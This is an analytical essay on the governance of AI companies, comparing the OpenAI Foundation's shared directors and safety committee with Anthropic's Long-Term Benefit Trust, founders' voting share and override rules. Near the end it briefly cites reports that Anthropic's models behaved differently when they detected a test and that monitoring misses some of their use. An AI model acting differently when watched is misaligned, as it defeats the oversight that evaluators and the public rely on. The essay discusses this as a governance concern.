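The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn addressed their letter to the committee, among others. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors and to set clear rules for working with them. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. This eases the researchers' fear that outside evaluators would lose access. The arrangement would help the committee most if the assessors reported to it directly.

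### The case for shared directors

Directors who sit on both boards hear about the company's plans, finances and problems at its meetings, so nobody needs to brief the Foundation separately. In 2023 OpenAI's directors complained that they learned too little, and a fully separate Foundation board could easily have a similar problem.

Sharing directors also makes it easier to agree on a strategy. Suppose the company's board wanted to spend $50 billion on data centres and a separate Foundation board thought this would start a dangerous race. The Foundation could replace the company's directors, but investors, staff and suppliers would not know which plan the company would end up following. Shared directors would probably settle the disagreement before either board voted.

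The OpenAI Foundation argues that its governance already leaves room for dissent. When it appointed Christiano, it called him "an independent voice" and said the Foundation was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. It also said the year-long reviews by the two attorneys general had strengthened its governance. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the rest of the board took the risks. His view carries some weight because he puts the risk of losing control of AI at 15% over the next three years and has little reason to flatter a complacent board, but he wrote it on the day he joined.

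### The case against

Shared directors have to supervise themselves. If the two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board wanted to remove one of the company's directors, they would need four more votes for a majority of the Foundation board's eleven members. All four would have to come from that director's colleagues on the company's board, who may have supported the decision that prompted the vote. If all nine shared directors recused themselves, the remaining two would be too few for a valid meeting under Delaware's default rules.

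Shared directors may also come to think mainly about the company, which has the staff and products and holds most of the meetings. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain warns that if most directors are loyal to the company first, the Foundation's power over appointments will mainly protect those directors from large shareholders. That protection has some value for the mission, since shareholders may push for faster releases, but it doesn't make the directors themselves more cautious.

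The concern extends beyond OpenAI's opponents. In *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence*, a commission that OpenAI set up to advise its nonprofit, led by Huerta, Lozano and colleagues (2025), urged OpenAI to strengthen the nonprofit's independence and its dedication to its mission.

Parent companies and their subsidiaries often share directors. This is mostly harmless when the parent owns all of the subsidiary, because their interests are then much the same. At OpenAI, shareholders other than the Foundation own about three quarters of the company, and they have no duty to the Foundation's mission.

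The information argument for shared directors is also weaker than it seems, because Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings as observers and learn most of what its directors learn without owing a duty to its shareholders. The strategy argument is better, but it supports having a few shared directors, not nine out of eleven.

Separate directors would not remove every conflict, because the Foundation depends on OpenAI's share price. If a delayed release reduced the value of its shares by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion, roughly 34 times what it gave in grants in 2025. The warrant adds to this pressure because it pays out only if the company grows very fast. Members of the safety committee are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests, but a director who hopes to fund cures for diseases may find the share price hard to ignore.

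### Proposals for stronger overseers

Separate directors could gain a majority on the Foundation's board in two ways. Four of the nine shared directors could leave the company's board, which would make six of the Foundation's eleven directors separate. Or the Foundation could appoint eight new separate directors, but a board of nineteen would be unwieldy. The first option is better, and the Foundation could appoint others to the empty seats on the company's board. The main drawback is a greater risk of open conflict between the boards, which the Foundation could reduce by agreeing in advance which decisions it will review.

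Giving the safety committee its own staff would be the easiest reform. In 2025 Not For Private Gain called for the committee to have full-time staff and expert consultants, and for the Foundation to have a chief executive independent of the company. Paying twenty specialists a generous $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or about 0.01% of the value of the Foundation's OpenAI holdings at the end of 2025. The Foundation should employ them directly, because staff on loan from the company might worry about their careers when they return. The staff would still need access to the company's systems, and could slow down releases by asking for tests that turn out to be unnecessary.

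Fixed terms and protection from removal would help overseers who already want to say no. The memorandum requires the committee's chair to come from outside the company's board, but it does not guarantee that Kolter keeps the job. If the Foundation's directors can still remove one another, as OpenAI's could in 2023, the nine shared directors could vote out the two who sit only on the Foundation's board. The memorandum would then require the Foundation to replace them, but it could choose people less likely to object.

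Caputo proposed similar protection from removal for staff in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its Preparedness team, which studied dangerous capabilities. The proposal was based on independent government agencies. The governors of the US Federal Reserve, for example, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. OpenAI's board would ratify the staff's appointments, and a separate fund would pay them so that their jobs did not depend on the company's growth. Caputo accepted that this would create friction and use resources.

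According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved its whole Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. Protecting individuals would not have been enough to protect the team. For such protection to work, a company would also have to require the board's consent before executives close or merge a safety team.

A fourteen-year term would be far too long for an AI company, where a director's technical knowledge can go out of date quickly and a poor appointment could do a lot of harm. A three-year term seems more reasonable, with removal only for misconduct or persistent neglect. The Foundation could also be required to give the attorneys general its reasons before removing a member of the safety committee.

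Congress wrote the Federal Reserve's protections into law, so a president cannot simply cancel them. But a nonprofit's board can usually change its own bylaws, including any rule that protects a troublesome director. Protection for the committee's members would therefore be more secure in the memorandum, which OpenAI cannot change on its own.

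## Anthropic's trust and its founders' controlling share

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders choose the other three, using a single share that the company created for its stock market listing in November 2026. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic, and none of its trustees sits on the company's board. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company it controls and shares most of its directors with it.

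### How the trust works

Most trusts hold property for particular people. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes Anthropic's trust as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage in pursuit of a goal. According to Anthropic's prospectus, that goal is to help ensure that the company responsibly balances its aims as a public benefit corporation. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue trustees for neglecting their task, so the trust agreement lets the company and some large, long-standing shareholders enforce its terms.

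The trust's power comes from its one Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share has no vote on general shareholder matters and no claim on Anthropic's profits. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they therefore cannot halt a model's release themselves and can only elect directors who would do so.

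The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trustees also advise the board and senior executives, so they presumably hear about much more. But neither example covers the results of safety tests, and trustees who choose directors partly for their judgment on safety would need to see some of those results.

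The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026 Lichtenberg listed four trustees and one vacancy:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Chris Stubbs, the Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October 2026

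Turnover among the trustees has been high. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined more recently and had also left by October.

### The board and its empty seat

| Director (October 2026) | Background | Role on the board | Who elects the seat after the listing |
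|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | – | Founders' share |
| Daniela Amodei | President and co-founder | Chair; nominating committee | Founders' share |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capital investor | – | Founders' share |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Lead independent director | Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | Safety and risk committee | Trust |
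| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Safety and risk committee | Trust |
| Vacant | – | – | Trust |

The trust's majority on the board has been fragile. On 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up most of the board. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had appointed in 2024, resigned 38 days after the announcement. The trust had still not replaced him by 7 October, according to loops.

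That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He and the other two directors elected by shareholders could therefore have won any ordinary vote against the trust's three. The trust lost its majority without being overridden, because it left a seat empty.

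Anthropic classes itself as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because of the trust's power over the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic uses the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. This is a little worrying, because Guo and Masulis found that boards hold chief executives to account more firmly when that committee is fully independent. The effect may be smaller at Anthropic, since the trust can elect its four directors whatever the committee thinks, but the committee may still suggest candidates to the trustees.

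### The founders' share

The founders' share, called Class F, belongs to a company whose members are the seven co-founders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more ordinary shares does not reduce that percentage.

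The share has no economic value, so the founders' voting power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly 10% of the company. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2%. Lichtenberg reports that founders can keep their voting power even after giving away 98%. The seven would then own about 0.2% of Anthropic, a far smaller stake than Zuckerberg has in Meta, and still control most of the general vote.

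A majority of the remaining founders decides how to use the share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shareholders, who therefore decide the outcome. For example, if ordinary shareholders supported a proposal by 70% to 30%, the founders' 50.1% would split the same way and the proposal would pass with 70%.

The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the company that holds it for 90 days. As founders leave, fewer people are needed to control it:

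| Founders remaining | Founders needed for a majority |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 or fewer | The share lapses after 90 days |

If the Amodei siblings were two of the last three founders, they could control the general vote of a company that investors expected to be worth $1.5 trillion. The rule seems designed to stop any one founder from having Musk's position at SpaceX, and it does, but it allows control to become very concentrated before the founders' control ends.

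Once the share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, and each director will serve a three-year term. A hostile buyer would then need several years to replace the directors whom ordinary shareholders elect.

### Who can amend or abolish the trust

Before the listing, people often said that shareholders with 85% of the votes could override the trust. The figure comes from Anthropic's 2024 charter, which *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* quotes. The charter offered two routes for changing the trust's powers:

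- the holders of 85% of the general voting power, not counting the trust's shares; or
- a required share of the founders' voting stock, half of the Series A preferred shares (an early group of investors' shares), and 75% of the voting power of the other preferred shares.

Even then, 85% was only one of the two thresholds. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that described this power as belonging to a supermajority of investors, and called it a "kill switch".

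Investors no longer have such a switch of their own. The founders' share carries 50.1% of the general vote, so all the other shareholders together cannot reach half, let alone 85%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic created Class E shares for employees other than the co-founders. These shares have no economic value and carry votes only on limited matters. Stokel-Walker likewise writes that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties.

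Anthropic has rewritten its charter since 2024, so the 85% figure may no longer be current. Mowshowitz's list of takeaways names the two groups but gives no percentages. The size of the employee majority matters a lot, because a popular chief executive could probably win half of the employees' votes within days, whereas a determined minority of just over 15% could save the trust if the founders needed 85%.

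Which document contains the override also matters, because it may determine whether the directors elected by the trust can block it. The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary share only if the trust agreed, so loops inferred that any way around the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished. Delaware law normally requires a board to propose a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, so the directors elected by the trust could refuse to propose an amendment that an override needed. They may have no such veto if the override works through the trust agreement.

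### If the trust wants a new chief executive

If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei should no longer run Anthropic, they could explain their concerns to the four directors they elected and replace any who disagreed. They could not dismiss him themselves, and they could not order those directors to do it, because directors have to use their own judgment.

Four directors are enough to win the vote even if all seven attend. If one of the trust's seats were empty, its three remaining directors could only tie with the other three. A tied motion fails, and Amodei could not break the tie because he would have a conflict of interest. So the trust would have to fill the seat before the vote, and the appointment might alert the founders.

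Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, would also have a conflict. Hastings, as lead independent director, would be the natural choice to lead the discussion. If both Amodeis recused themselves, the trust's directors would need only three of the remaining five votes.

Dismissing Dario Amodei as CEO would not remove him from the board, since the trust cannot fill or empty his seat. He would also keep his say over the founders' share. The founders could then ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get Altman back in 2023, but Anthropic's employees could vote for a similar reversal without anyone resigning.

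The trust's directors could therefore easily win the first vote and lose their seats a few weeks later. They would have a much better chance if some of the co-founders agreed with them, because the other founders need a majority to use their share. An explanation that convinced the staff would also help. Both are reasons to talk to the other co-founders before the vote, although this could warn Amodei.

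### If the founders want to curb the trust

The founders might want to weaken the trust if, for example, its directors kept delaying profitable models. Their 50.1% share does not let them choose trustees or remove the trust's directors. They would need the employees' support to change the trust's powers without its consent.

It is unclear how independently employees would vote. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern with safety, and some would probably defend the trust for that reason. But the founders include Anthropic's chief executive and president, who have a lot of influence over employees' careers. Employees who own ordinary shares would also gain from faster releases.

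The founders could also influence the trust less openly, by lobbying the trustees, suggesting friendly candidates for vacant seats or telling the trust no more than the rules require. One-year terms make this easier than long ones would. A trustee who annoys the others can lose the seat within a year, so the founders would need to persuade only three of the five trustees.

The trust could respond by electing tougher directors or explaining its objections in public. If the founders abolished the trust, Anthropic would still be a public benefit corporation, and KSL reports that the company's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public purpose. That protection would be much weaker, because only shareholders could enforce it.

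### If investors oppose a costly safety decision

If Anthropic held back a new model for six months and its share price fell by a third, ordinary shareholders could not replace any director unless the founders agreed or deadlocked, because ordinary shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general vote. Amazon and Google have even less formal power, because they mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires it. Shareholders could sue, but the legal test for public benefit corporations favors directors.

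Investors can still sell their shares. A low share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in shares, and employees whose savings shrink may press for a release. They can do this from within the company or by leaving for a rival, whether or not they have a vote.

Suppliers could exert more pressure than shareholders. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic needs its revenue to grow very fast to pay for them. Suppliers don't have to threaten the directors, who know that a long delay would make the bills harder to pay.

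But the company can afford a short delay. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it then raised $81.3 billion. Losing a tenth of a quarter's revenue would cost Anthropic $1.7 billion, a little over 1% of what it had before the listing. Suppliers also depend on Anthropic, and a supplier that expects tens of billions of dollars from it has little reason to cut it off over a few months' delay.

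It is less clear who at Anthropic would make this decision. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that the company defer to its board on releasing a dangerous model. The safety and risk committee could in principle make the decision, but its two members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, and neither is an AI researcher. If the executives can release a model without asking the board, the trust's majority helps only if its directors find out in time and call a vote.

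### The case for the design

Trustees with no financial stake can support a costly delay without losing money. Anthropic designed the trust to give its trustees this independence, and to make directors balance profit against the public interest when decisions have consequences far beyond the company. That independence is an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on OpenAI's share price.

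The trustees are also separate from the directors they oversee, so if one of Anthropic's directors performs badly, the trustees can decide whether to remove that director without having taken part in the board's decisions themselves. At the OpenAI Foundation, most of the people deciding on a removal would have taken part in the board's decisions.

The structure also protects the company from short-term pressure. In *Berkeley Law professor*, the law professor Gadinis (2026) sets out the argument that directors elected by a trust could put the public first and withstand a falling share price. Gadinis also cites the founders' letter in the prospectus, where they describe holding back their most capable model until they had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". This is decent evidence that the founders will sometimes give up revenue for safety,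 but weaker evidence that the trust protects the company, because the founders do not credit the trustees with the decision.

There is also a good argument for letting someone override the trust. Four or five unelected people could make a serious mistake, lose interest, or fall under the influence of a rival or a government, and without an override nobody could correct them. Requiring both the founders and the employees to agree seems a sensible safeguard against misuse of the override.

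### The case against

The founders helped choose the first trustees, and earlier trustees chose the later ones. Frazier called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders' influence should fade as the first trustees leave, and only one of the four trustees in October 2026, Shah, was an original member. But trustees who elect their successors can keep choosing similar people for decades, and the founders can still influence them informally.

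The override is a more serious problem, because it is most likely to succeed when the trust most needs to resist it. Few people would object if the trust removed an unpopular chief executive, and nobody would use the override. But if it removed a popular one for ignoring a danger that most employees had not seen, the founders and staff might well unite against it. The override protects the company from the trust's mistakes, but it could also protect a chief executive whom the trust was right to remove, and employees would have to decide quickly whether the trust was right.

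Critics also point out that the trust has visibly done little. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The post warned that actual power in an AI company may not match formal powers, as OpenAI's board discovered. Since then the trust has elected directors, but it does not appear to have removed one or appointed anyone against the founders' wishes.

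Years without a public dispute between the founders and trustees are not much evidence that the trust works. Defenders can reply that the two groups may agree or settle disagreements privately, but outsiders would see the same thing if the trustees were deferring to the founders.

Anthropic's secrecy made this harder to judge. When Liddell joined the board in February 2026, Anthropic did not say who had appointed him. Kingston, a business ethics professor, first thought the trust had chosen him, then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's directors. Months later, loops concluded by a process of elimination that the trust had chosen Liddell. Outsiders should not have to work out who elected a director of such an important company. In October, loops urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might limit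 whom the trust can appoint.

Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members in October knew a lot about health, economics, national security and physics, but none was known mainly for work on keeping AI systems under control. Anthropic has tended to present new trustees as people who understand geopolitics and institutions. That experience is useful for choosing directors, and trustees can ask specialists for advice. But Gadinis notes Anthropic's warnings that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that its monitoring misses some of their use. Trustees without technical expertise may struggle to tell whether the directors they chose are asking the right questions about these problems.

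The easiest remedy would be to appoint a safety researcher to the trust's fifth seat and another to any vacant seat on the board. Researchers with the right knowledge often have ties to Anthropic or a rival, so the trust would have to check those ties carefully. It could also set itself a deadline of, say, 60 days for filling any vacancy among its directors, since an empty seat can leave it without a majority on the board.

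### What investors gave up

Investors also complain that they cannot remove the founders or the trust. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected Razavi to the board. If she did not approve some new share issues, this triggered protection against dilution. The founders' share now gives them the power to decide who fills that seat. The prospectus warns that ordinary shareholders will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

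Investors bought the shares anyway, in the largest stock market listing to date, and the price rose on the first day. They may have wanted a part of Anthropic's growth badly enough to accept weak rights. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with several classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. But founders of very promising companies can demand more votes, so the extra votes may result from good prospects rather than cause good returns.

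The safety critics and the investors want different things. If public shareholders could outvote the founders, they could more easily replace directors allied with a negligent chief executive, but they could also fill those seats with directors who push for faster releases. The critics would gain more from a stronger trust, which would not give investors more power.

A fixed expiry date for the founders' share might help both groups somewhat. The Council of Institutional Investors generally favours a seven-year limit, whereas Anthropic's founders could keep control for decades if three of them stay. If their share expired after seven years, ordinary shareholders would then elect three directors and the trust would still elect four. The founders would also find it harder to organise an override. But the founders may be more willing to give up revenue for safety than the shareholders who replace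 them. If so, the trust would have to resist shareholder pressure for revenue without the founders' help.
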